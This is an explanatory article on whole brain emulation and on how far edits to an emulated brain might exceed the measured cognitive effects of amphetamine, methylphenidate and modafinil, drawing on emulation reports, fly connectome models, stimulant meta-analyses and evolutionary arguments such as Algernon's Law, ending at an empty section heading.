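# Enhancing an emulated brain: how far changes to a simulation could go beyond drugs such as amphetamine

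## What a brain emulation is, and what would count as enhancing one

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as computer software. Engineers would scan the brain finely enough to record its neurons and the connections between them, build a model from the scan, and run it. If the copy were good enough, it would behave as the original brain would, so an emulation of a person would remember that person's childhood and hold that person's opinions. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal.

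Enhancing an emulation means changing it so that the mind it runs becomes more capable than the person it copies. Correcting an error in the scan would only be a repair. Healthy people already try to enhance themselves with drugs, mainly amphetamine, methylphenidate (best known as Ritalin) and modafinil, which doctors prescribe for sleepiness. The measured effects of these drugs provide a baseline for judging changes to an emulation. A drug reaches the whole brain through the blood, and living tissue limits what anyone can do beyond that. Software would allow both much finer and much larger changes. Nobody knows whether these would bring larger gains, and nobody can yet test this on a human mind.

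### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from a workshop at Oxford University, divides the work of emulating a brain into three steps. The first is a scan, in which a laboratory would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice under a microscope, destroying the brain in the process. The workshop's participants thought the scan would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres to capture synapses, the tiny junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

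Next, software would trace every neuron through the stack of images, locate the synapses and sort the neurons into types. Each type needs a mathematical description of how it responds to its inputs. Much of that must come from experiments on living cells, since a dead slice shows a neuron's shape but little of its behaviour. A common and very simple description is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which reduces the cell to one voltage. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and between signals it leaks back towards its resting value. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, passes a signal to every neuron it connects to, and resets. More elaborate descriptions divide the cell into compartments and model the ion channels, the pores through which electric current enters and leaves.

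In the last step, a computer runs all these equations together, moment by moment, along with a simulated body and surroundings so that the brain has something to perceive and act on. The result is an emulated mind, which may or may not be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom set that question aside.

A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but it would most likely invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The distinction is basic to enhancement because we can learn about a person by altering part of a model only if that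 part corresponds to something in the person's brain.

People might be able to emulate a brain without understanding much about how thought works. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a database of the brain's parts, plus local rules for how those parts affect one another, could be enough, and that intelligence would emerge from running them. Enhancing the emulation could be harder, because the first people able to edit a mind might have a complete list of its parts but little idea which ones to change.

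### Fidelity decides what anyone can alter

An emulation's fidelity is how much biological detail it represents. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract "computational modules" down to quantum interactions between molecules. The middle levels matter most here. The right-hand column of the table below is an inference from their descriptions.

| Level | What the model represents | What an editor could therefore change |
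|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons, and the links between them | The strength of those links |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses | Wiring, firing thresholds, individual synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents, voltages and modulation states | The channels in a neuron's membrane |
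| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | The amount of dopamine around a group of cells |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and gene activity | The number of receptors of a given type |

A receptor is a protein on a neuron's surface that responds to a particular chemical, and many drugs work by activating or blocking one type of receptor. A typical level 4 model has no variables representing receptors, so it can't directly simulate these drugs. A modeller could approximate a drug by multiplying the strength of certain synapses, but the multiplier would have to come from measurements on living brains, and any effect that nobody had measured would be missing. Some receptors are ion channels, so they are included at level 5. Dopamine receptors act through slower chains of chemical reactions inside the cell, which require a more detailed model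 than level 5.

In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, the consensus was that emulation would require detail at levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped that coarser models would be enough, and two others thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The consensus range includes some models detailed enough to simulate a drug's action and some that are not. A level 4 emulation might behave like the person in every ordinary respect but lack the components a simulated stimulant would act on.

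All of this assumes that some adequate level exists. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation, meaning that above a certain size the fine detail stops making a difference, much as a computer's logic can be described without following each electric current. They accept that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such cut-off. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, criticised their report in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objected that it dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structure and did not explicitly address "system identification", the problem of working out what rules an unknown component follows. Without that, he argued, questions about the right level of detail have no firm basis. Eleven years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary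 biological details as a central unresolved question.

Enhancing an emulation would be worth little unless its synapses could change. Brains store long-term memories largely by changing their synapses, which neuroscientists call plasticity. A model with fixed synapses can react and use what the original brain had already learned, but it cannot learn anything lasting. If someone made such a mind twice as quick at solving problems, it would solve a puzzle and later have no memory of the solution, and it could never pick up a new language or trade. It would still be useful for tasks short enough to finish in one sitting, but much of the value of a better mind lies in what it goes on to learn. Sandberg and Bostrom accordingly require a model that emulates even a generic member of a species to have that species' full capacity for learning.

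### Three kinds of change

A parameter change alters a quantity that many neurons share. For example, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the fruit fly's brain in which a single number sets how strongly each synapse moves the voltage of the next neuron. Raising that number by ten per cent strengthens all the connections at once. Drugs work in roughly this way, though usually on one chemical system at a time.

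A local edit is more selective than any drug because it alters chosen neurons or synapses and leaves the rest unchanged. Shiu and colleagues made such edits when they silenced neurons one at a time to see which ones the fly needs for feeding.

Enlargement adds neurons or connections that the original brain lacked. For example, an engineer could insert a million neurons into the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that people rely on for planning, and connect them to their neighbours. Nobody has tried anything like this on an emulation of a person, because no such emulation exists yet.

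The boundaries between these categories are slightly blurry. Strengthening every dopamine receptor in one small patch of cortex could count as either a parameter change or a local edit. An emulation that learns will also form new connections on its own, as living brains do, but this is ordinary learning rather than enlargement.

Several other operations would take little extra effort once a mind runs as software, and they would leave its design unchanged. A faster computer could run an emulation at ten times normal speed, so that it got through a day's thinking in 2.4 hours, but it would have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Copying an emulation produces a second mind of the same ability, which then diverges from the first as their experiences differ. A saved state is a stored copy of an emulation at one moment, which an operator can use to restart or duplicate it. Restoring a saved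 state undoes whatever happened since, including a failed enhancement, but it doesn't make the emulation cleverer than it was when saved. How much useful work speed and copying could add is a separate question from whether the mind itself has improved.

### How to measure an improvement

Researchers who study enhancement give a group of people a drug, give a comparable group a placebo, and test both. The raw difference in scores means little by itself, since a two-point gain could be large on one test and trivial on another. They therefore divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. (On many tests about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) The result is the standardised mean difference, written d:

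d = (average with the drug − average with placebo) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the placebo group remembers 50 words on average and the drug group 52, with a standard deviation of 10. Then d = 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a d of 0.2 corresponds to 0.2 × 15 = 3 IQ points. That gain would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile. A d of 1 would be 15 points and would move the same person to about the 84th.

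The conversion only changes the units, and it is easy to misuse. A drug that improves memory for words by 0.2 standard deviations has not raised anyone's intelligence by three points, because an IQ score combines many different tasks and the drug may do nothing for the others. The figure also depends on how much scores vary within the group tested. If the volunteers were university students whose scores had a standard deviation of only 5 words, the same two-word gain would give a d of 0.4, or "6 IQ points".

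IQ stops being a useful measure at the top of the scale, because it describes a person's rank among other people. On a normal distribution, roughly one person in 30,000 has an IQ of at least 160, and fewer than one in 70 billion has an IQ of at least 200, which is far more people than are alive. An IQ of 300 would therefore give almost no information about what an enhanced emulation could do.

Scoring better on a test is also different from doing better work. A test takes perhaps an hour and has right answers, and the person taking it knows what to do. Work is mostly not like this, and it depends on knowledge built up over years, choosing which problem to attack, noticing one's own errors and getting along with colleagues. A change that made someone quicker and more confident could raise their test score but make their work worse if they also checked it less. A small gain in persistence might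 hardly show in an hour's testing but matter a good deal over a year. Sandberg and Bostrom include a standard closer to work, under which an emulation succeeds if it can fill a social role, for instance by performing all the tasks of some normally human job. An enhancement could be tested in the same way, by comparing how well the enhanced and unmodified emulations do the same job.

### Where the technology stood in 2025 and 2026

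Maps of wiring have come furthest. Zanichelli and colleagues count complete synapse-level maps, or connectomes, for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest so far by number of neurons. Maps of mammal brains are far less complete. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain in the 2025 report is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The human equivalent is about the same size, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. A whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

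Recording what neurons do is harder. No research group has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution, even in the worm, which has only 302. This lack of data limits the models. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "minimal brain emulation", which would need, among other things, an accurate connectome, neurons with internal compartments, connections that grow and disappear with experience, and several interacting systems of neuromodulation (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond). They rated existing models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. Neuromodulation is mostly absent from these models.

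The fly model of Shiu and colleagues shows how well wiring alone can predict a reflex. It represents about 127,000 neurons, all as leaky integrate-and-fire units. The team activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one at a time, and it predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. In living flies, 10 of those 11 did, and four of the 95 types that the model ruled out had some effect. Sugar-sensing neurons could drive the feeding response in all 100 simulations with the true wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. The model has no neuromodulation, however, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that this explains some of its errors.

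In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body and released a video of the fly walking, grooming and eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but acknowledged that it could not form long-term memories. The 91 per cent figure comes from the earlier paper and does not measure the fly in the video. In that paper, 91 per cent of 164 tested predictions about feeding and grooming circuits matched experiments, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?") in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

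The brain model in the demonstration also does less than it appears to. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's engineers translated the activity of a small set of neurons into simple commands such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers in the body, already trained to imitate a fly, then moved the legs. The Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes brain emulation, called this a puppet effect in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), because almost any signal can look like behaviour when it drives a body that can already walk. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* added that a short script of rules (groom if dusty, feed on sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

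Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx*, a preprint from the same month. They linked the worm's wiring to a fly's body, trained a network to translate between the two, and got the body to walk. Since the worm has no legs, good walking was not evidence of a good brain model. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that without published details nobody could tell whether Eon's fly was more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, lead author of the 2024 model and now Eon's head of engineering, agreed in the same article that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The critics seem right about the word "upload". Their objection doesn't affect the 2024 results, which came from the brain model alone and included the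 shuffled control.

Carboncopies Foundation also insists that validating an emulation means checking that its internal activity matches the living brain's, regardless of how well it performs a task. An enhanced emulation deliberately differs from its original, so it has no living brain to match. Researchers would have to validate the unmodified copy before altering it, or they could not tell an improvement or a side effect from a modelling error. Current fly models are not ready for even this first step. Eon Systems lists internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes as "largely missing" from its own model. These include much of what a stimulant would act on and much of what a fly would need to benefit from being cleverer.

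As of October 2026 nobody has emulated a mammal, and no team appears to claim that it has. The nearest thing is a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to ScienceBlog's *A Virtual Mouse Brain Lights Up a New Frontier*. Its makers built it from general databases of cell types and connections, so it doesn't copy any particular mouse, and one of them described it to the Allen Institute as "only the first step". Eon says its next goal is the mouse brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could recreate the brain function of a small animal within several years and that human emulation might arrive in our lifetime. Januszewski and Jain, writing in September 2026, say only that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

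## What amphetamine and similar drugs do for healthy people

Amphetamine, methylphenidate and modafinil all raise levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, two of the brain's neuromodulators. Dopamine is important for motivation and for learning from rewards, and noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) for alertness. The neurons that produce them are in a few small clusters deep in the brain, but their fibres reach most of it, so a drug that changes the level of either chemical affects many circuits at once.

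### How the drugs act

A neuron stores dopamine in vesicles, tiny sacs near its synapses. When the neuron fires, some vesicles empty their dopamine into the space outside, where it activates receptors on nearby cells. Transporter proteins in the neuron's membrane then pull most of the dopamine back inside. This ends the signal and lets the neuron reuse the dopamine.

Amphetamine disrupts this cycle at several points. It enters the neuron through the dopamine transporter, which collects less dopamine as a result. Once inside, it acts on the protein that loads the vesicles, so dopamine leaks out of them into the cell. It also makes the dopamine transporter run backwards and pump this loose dopamine out, so the level outside rises even when the neuron isn't firing. Amphetamine does much the same to neurons that release noradrenaline.

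Methylphenidate blocks the transporters without making them run backwards, so dopamine and noradrenaline stay outside the neuron for longer after release. Modafinil also blocks the dopamine transporter, but only weakly, and its other effects are harder to establish. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) reports that modafinil influences noradrenaline, raises glutamate (the brain's main excitatory chemical) in some regions and lowers GABA (the main inhibitory one) in others. Pharmacologists know a good deal about what the three drugs do at the synapse, but much less about how this changes thinking. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calls the exact mechanisms of enhancement "currently unknown" for all three.

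### Why the same dose can help one person and hinder another

Working memory is the ability to hold a few things in mind while using them, as in mental arithmetic. It relies on the prefrontal cortex and seems to work best at a moderate level of dopamine. Performance drops when dopamine is lower or higher, so a graph of performance against dopamine looks like an upside-down U.

A toy equation shows what follows from this. Let D be a person's normal dopamine level, D* the best level, and k a number for how steeply performance falls away from the best:

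performance = best possible − k × (D* − D)²

If a dose adds an amount Δ to the person's dopamine, their performance changes by

k × Δ × [2 × (D* − D) − Δ]

This is positive only when D* − D is greater than Δ/2. In other words, people gain only if they start below the optimum by more than half of what the dose adds. Suppose k is 1 and the dose adds 2 units. Someone 3 units below the optimum gains 8 points. Someone 1 unit below gains nothing, because they overshoot by as much as they were previously short, and someone already at the optimum loses 4 points. The true curve surely isn't this tidy, but any inverted U has two of the same consequences. A trial can find no average effect even though the drug helped some people and harmed others, and no dose can take anyone higher than the top of the curve. (Why evolution didn't put everyone at the top is a separate puzzle.)

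The best-known human evidence comes from a gene called COMT, which codes for an enzyme that breaks dopamine down. The enzyme matters most in the prefrontal cortex because that region has few dopamine transporters. The gene has two common versions, Val and Met. The Met enzyme is less active, so people with two Met copies probably have more dopamine there than people with two Val copies. Mattay, Goldberg and colleagues (2003), in *Catechol O-methyltransferase val158-met genotype and individual variation in the brain response*, used this difference to test the inverted U. They gave volunteers 0.25 mg of amphetamine per kilogram, or about 17 mg for a 68 kg person. They then scanned the volunteers' brains during the n-back, a working-memory task in which a person watches a series of items and has to remember the one that came two or three places earlier. The volunteers also sorted cards by a rule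 that changed without warning.

Amphetamine improved performance in the Val/Val group. People with two Met copies (Met/Met), who tend to have better prefrontal function without the drug, got no benefit when the memory load was low or moderate, and Mattay and colleagues found that the drug worsened their performance when the load was high. The inverted U predicts this if the Met/Met group starts near the top of the curve.

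However, the experiment's genotype comparison rested on only 6 Met/Met and 10 Val/Val people, as Wardle, Hart and colleagues (2012) point out in *Does COMT genotype influence the effects of d-amphetamine on executive functioning?* They tried to replicate the behavioural result in a larger sample, and Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015), in *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, list their outcome as null. A brain-imaging study, *Cortical Dopamine Transmission*, also found that COMT genotype didn't influence amphetamine's effect on dopamine in the cortex, which undermines the proposed explanation as well as the result.

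*COMT Val158Met Genotype Determines the Direction of Cognitive Effects* reports a similar reversal with a different drug, tolcapone, which blocks the COMT enzyme directly. Tolcapone improved n-back scores in Val carriers and worsened them in Met carriers. Genotype and drug together accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in scores, which is a large share for one gene and one drug.

Simpler evidence for the inverted U comes from several trials in which people who scored badly on placebo gained most from a stimulant. But regression to the mean can produce the same pattern. Scores on any given day are partly luck, so people who happened to do badly on the placebo day will tend to do better on another day, even without a drug. Avoiding this problem requires a third session that measures ability separately from the drug and placebo days, and most of the trials didn't include one. The inverted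 U is plausible, and animal experiments also support it, but a COMT test can't yet show which side of the curve a person is on.

### What the pooled trials show

Most stimulant trials are small, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to the more precise ones. Ilieva, Hook and Farah pooled 48 placebo-controlled studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate, with 1,409 participants in all. They measured effects as Hedges' g, the standardised mean difference d with a slight correction for small samples.

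They also checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than null ones. If small studies with low or negative effects seem to be missing, a method called trim and fill adds imaginary ones to balance the set and recalculates the average. The table gives the original and adjusted averages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the original.

| Ability | Studies | Effect | After trim and fill |
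|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory control (stopping a habitual response) | 24 | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.30) | 0.20 |
| Working memory | 20 | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.27) | 0.06 |
| Memory tested within 30 minutes | 12 | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.38) | 0.12 |
| Memory tested after an hour to a week | 11 | 0.45 (0.27 to 0.63) | 0.26 |

If the result for delayed memory is right, stimulants may help the brain store what a person has learned more than they help the person take it in. But the six largest effects all came from one laboratory, which gave low doses to men only and often tested them days later. Most of the other studies gave higher doses to groups of men and women and tested them after two hours. These differences in method could explain the gap between large and small effects, in which case the correction for publication bias may be too harsh. The laboratory's results could also have been unusually good for reasons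 that nobody has identified. Independent groups would need to repeat the long-delay experiments to find out.

Roberts and colleagues analysed the drugs separately and added modafinil. They included 47 studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep and looked only at the effects of a single dose or the first day of a course.

| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Abilities with a significant gain |
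|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | Updating working memory, 0.28 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | Recall, 0.43; sustained attention, 0.42; inhibitory control, 0.27 |
| d-amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | None |

The evidence on d-amphetamine, the more potent of amphetamine's two mirror-image forms, is too weak to establish a benefit or to rule one out. Roberts and colleagues found an average effect of 0.21, the same as for methylphenidate, but there were fewer studies and their results varied more, so the confidence interval runs from slight harm to a moderate benefit. They also tested whether the effect was too small to matter, meaning below 0.2 in either direction, and couldn't show that it was. (Modafinil's overall effect did pass this test, so it is probably real but very small.) These results don't support their conclusion that d-amphetamine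 "produces no improvements in cognition" or their suggestion to drop it from future research.

The average effect of d-amphetamine on sustained attention was 1.08, which would be enormous, but it came from only three studies and the interval ran from −0.40 to 2.55. The drug's average effect on recall was −0.10. That looks inconsistent with the gain in delayed memory in the earlier meta-analysis, though Roberts and colleagues did not separate memory tested after days from memory tested after minutes.

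Missing data probably make the drugs look better than they are. Roberts and colleagues left out 22 papers because they could not get the necessary statistics, and many of these reported no effect. Estimates have also come down over time. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an older meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues that put the effect of methylphenidate as high as d = 1.4, more than three times the largest figure for it in the table above.

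### Feeling sharper and working harder

The benefits appear small, yet many users are convinced the drugs work. Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2012), in *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts*, tested one explanation, that stimulants improve people's opinion of their performance more than the performance itself. They recruited 46 healthy people aged 21 to 30 who had never taken stimulants. After a baseline session, each person took 20 mg of mixed amphetamine salts (sold as Adderall) on one day and an identical-looking placebo on another, without knowing which was which. The researchers took 13 measures of memory, self-control, creativity, intelligence and scholastic achievement.

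Adderall did not improve any of the 13 measures for the group as a whole, but participants believed the active capsule had enhanced their performance more than the placebo had. The separate baseline session also let the team check whether less able people gained more, while avoiding bias from regression to the mean. There were signs of this in word recall, finding shapes hidden in a picture and Raven's matrices (a test of abstract reasoning), but not in most of the other tasks.

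The trial was large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.5 on any one measure, but it would probably have missed an effect of 0.2. The result is therefore compatible with the small gains in the meta-analyses, though it counts against the idea that Adderall makes most healthy people much cleverer. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, another placebo-controlled trial, the drug also had no effect on thinking but improved the volunteers' sense of wellbeing. However, some of them had nearly perfect scores on the attention test, which left little room for improvement.

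Short laboratory tasks may also be a poor test of whether these drugs help. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke and colleagues (2017) had 39 chess players play timed games against a computer. On all three substances, the players spent longer thinking, lost more games by running out of time, and did no better overall than on placebo. Methylphenidate and modafinil showed a benefit only when the researchers excluded games lost on time or adjusted for game duration. The extra thinking may have improved the players' moves, but they didn't adapt to the time limit.

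Bowman and colleagues chose the knapsack task, which has no simple method of solution. A person sees a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and has to choose the most valuable combination that stays under a weight limit. The "greedy" method of adding items in order of value per unit of weight finds the best answer on easy versions but fails on harder ones, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

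Forty people aged 18 to 35 attempted eight of these problems, twice each, in four sessions at least a week apart. They took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of d-amphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, in an order that varied between people. They had up to four minutes per attempt. Across all sessions they found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change how often they found it. The average value of the knapsacks they submitted was slightly lower on the drugs.

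They tried harder. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt on methylphenidate, and about 19 seconds longer on d-amphetamine. The methylphenidate group worked almost as long on the easiest problems as the placebo group did on the hardest. People on either drug also moved items in and out of the knapsack six or seven more times. Modafinil had smaller effects on both time and number of moves, neither significant. But the average gain in value per move fell on all three drugs, and people's first full knapsack had less in common with the best one. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs made people more persistent but less systematic.

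People whose moves were more productive than average on placebo also tended to be less productive than average on a drug, and vice versa. The correlation was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for d-amphetamine. Regression to the mean would pull people towards the middle but wouldn't normally carry them past it, so the drugs may have disrupted strategies that had been working well. This roughly fits the inverted U, but the study had only 40 people, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

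The same volunteers took standard tests of reaction time, planning, working memory and stopping an action. A drug's effect on a person's scores in these tests did not predict its effect on their performance in the knapsack task. This is a problem for the meta-analyses, because their data come almost entirely from tests like these.

### Alertness and reward rather than attention

If stimulants mainly make people more willing to work, their effects on the brain should resemble those of wakefulness and motivation more than those of better attention. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, tested this with brain scans from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which follows nearly 12,000 American children. They had complete data for 5,795 children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a prescribed stimulant on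 the morning of the scan. They measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together while a person rests.

The largest differences between children on and off stimulants were in regions that control movement and reflect how awake a person is. The next largest were in networks that help judge what is rewarding enough to be worth doing. Networks for attention and deliberate control showed no significant difference, although the study had a 95 per cent chance of detecting one. The pattern across the brain also resembled that of children who slept longer (correlation 0.58).

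To check that the drug itself caused the differences, the team scanned five healthy adults on and off 40 mg of methylphenidate, for about three hours each in total. The main differences appeared again. Kay and colleagues argue that stimulants make dull tasks feel more worthwhile, so people stick at them for longer, which looks like better attention.

The evidence is limited because nobody assigned the children to take stimulants and the only controlled comparison had five people. Resting scans could also miss a change that appears only when someone is concentrating. The team repeated the analysis with scans taken during an n-back task and found a similar pattern, though with many fewer children on stimulants. The conclusion also agrees with the knapsack results, which came from a very different kind of experiment.

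In the study, children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) did better on every cognitive measure if they took a stimulant. Children who slept too little got better school grades if they took one, about the same grades as well-rested children who didn't. Children without ADHD who slept enough did no better in grades, general test scores or accuracy if they took a stimulant, but their reactions were about 100 milliseconds faster.

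Tired people have low arousal, and a drug that increases noradrenaline can raise it. Roberts and colleagues note that an earlier meta-analysis found larger effects of modafinil on memory and executive function (such as planning and self-control) in sleep-deprived people than in rested ones. However, *Prescription stimulants in individuals with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* describes an experiment in which methylphenidate did not improve the thinking of sleep-deprived young adults. The drugs also don't undo the harm that long-term lack of sleep does to health.

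The usual explanation of ADHD is that people with it have lower levels of dopamine and noradrenaline in the prefrontal cortex and connected regions. If so, they start on the rising side of the inverted U and have more room to improve before they reach the top. The gains from medication can be large. *Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) stimulant medications as cognitive enhancers* reports that adults with ADHD who took their medication had roughly normal long-term memory for a story, while those who didn't take it remembered less. Such gains bring people up to an ordinary level, so they are a poor guide to what a dopamine change would do for an emulated mind that was already well rested and functioning normally.

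### The main harms

Amphetamine and methylphenidate can be addictive. United Nations drug conventions restrict both as Schedule II substances because of their potential for abuse. People who become dependent take the drug compulsively despite the damage it does, and stopping can cause depression and suicidal thoughts. Modafinil is less likely to be abused, probably because it acts only weakly on the dopamine transporter. Stimulants can also strain the heart and disturb sleep, and the harm from lost sleep may outweigh the drug's benefits.

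The most serious mental risk is psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality and may have delusions or hallucinations. The review *Amphetamines* describes a study that compared 110,923 patients on amphetamine with the same number on methylphenidate. Among the amphetamine patients, 237 (0.21 per cent) received a new diagnosis of psychosis and a prescription for an antipsychotic drug, compared with 106 (0.10 per cent) of the methylphenidate patients.

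The risk of psychosis or mania from amphetamine seems to depend heavily on dose. In *Risk of Incident Psychosis and Mania With Prescription Amphetamines*, Moran and colleagues (2024) compared young people admitted to hospital for a first episode of psychosis or mania with patients admitted for other psychiatric conditions. Recent amphetamine use was associated with 2.7 times the odds of psychosis or mania, and doses above the equivalent of 30 mg of d-amphetamine a day with 5.3 times the odds. The researchers found no increase for methylphenidate.

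Studies like these can't fully separate the drug's effects from the reasons for prescribing it. *Risk of Newly Diagnosed Psychotic Symptoms in Youth Receiving Medications* also found a raised risk on amphetamine (1.6 times) but no raised risk on methylphenidate. However, the risk was twice as high on atomoxetine, an ADHD drug that isn't a stimulant, so part of the association may come from the patients' underlying condition. A meta-analysis of 16 studies, summarised by Lampropoulou in *Clinical research updates*, found that 2.76 per cent of people with ADHD who took stimulants developed psychotic symptoms. That figure doesn't show how many would have developed them without the drugs, and the studies varied widely.

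Almost all these patients had ADHD or another diagnosis and were taking the drugs regularly. A healthy student who takes one 10 mg tablet before an exam probably faces a much lower risk than these patients. Someone who keeps raising the dose to get a stronger effect could face a higher risk, and the larger doses can also reduce the benefit by taking the person past the top of the inverted U.

### The size of the gain

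A single dose probably improves a given mental ability in a healthy, rested adult by 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, with an average most likely between 0.1 and 0.2. The overall estimates for the three drugs lie between 0.12 and 0.21, and most estimates for separate abilities are 0.2 or below after correction for publication bias. Memory after a delay is the ability most likely to improve by more. The uncorrected estimate of 0.45 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 67th, and the corrected estimate of 0.26 would move them to about the 60th. People who start well below their best dopamine level may gain more than the average, and others will perform worse than they would without the drug.

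Nobody has shown that these drugs raise general intelligence by even 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (1.5 to 3 IQ points), and Adderall did not improve abstract reasoning in the group that Ilieva, Boland and Farah tested. The figures come from single doses and short tests, so the average gain for complicated work over months or years is unknown. The chess and knapsack experiments suggest that it could be zero or slightly negative. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training. A change to an emulated brain would therefore not need to be dramatic to beat the drugs. A reliable improvement of half a standard deviation across many abilities, lasting for as long as the emulation ran, would be well beyond anything that trials of these drugs have shown in healthy people.

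## Why evolution may have left few easy improvements

Mutations can do some of what a stimulant does. For example, the Met version of the COMT gene probably gives people more dopamine in the prefrontal cortex for their whole lives. The Val version is also common, which is evidence that the extra dopamine has drawbacks or doesn't help everyone think better. Otherwise, people with the Met version should have left more descendants, and almost everyone should have it by now. The same reasoning applies to any simple change to a brain, including one an engineer might make to an emulation, and it suggests that easy improvements will be rare.

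The argument needs four premises about the proposed change:

1. It would have helped our ancestors survive and have children.
2. A mutation could have produced it.
3. The mutation has had enough time to spread.
4. It had no cost large enough to cancel the benefit.

If all four premises were true of a change, nearly everyone would already have it, so at least one must be false of any change that people lack. If a missing change looks helpful, a mutation could easily have produced it and there was plenty of time, then the change most likely has a drawback that nobody has noticed.

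### Algernon's Law

Yudkowsky (1996) stated the argument as a rule in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery temporarily makes a mouse, and then a man, far more intelligent.

He reasons that the human brain grew quickly in recent evolutionary time but has now reached a local optimum, where any small change makes the design worse, though some larger set of changes might improve it. Mutations that brought large gains with few drawbacks would already have spread, so any simple ones still missing must have side effects that outweigh their benefits.

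The rule still allows small gains, and large gains that need many coordinated changes. An evolutionary disadvantage only means having fewer descendants, which many people wouldn't mind. Yudkowsky expects that enhancing one part of the brain would often take neurons from another, and that the loss would probably exceed the gain because the brain's systems work best with their usual share. But someone might accept losing their sense of direction to become the best mathematician alive, and people who used the mathematics might also think the trade worthwhile.

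Yudkowsky also suggests that engineers could get round the rule by designing a package of changes that are harmful one at a time but compensate for each other when made together. Natural selection would take a very long time to assemble such a package, because each step leaves people worse off. He compares his rule to Murphy's law, which engineers plan around, and adds that "it can't be outwitted by accident".

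The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is his claim that all the major useful mutations seem to have happened already. If the brain expanded recently, selection may not have finished improving it. The rapid change he describes supports that conclusion at least as well as his own.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

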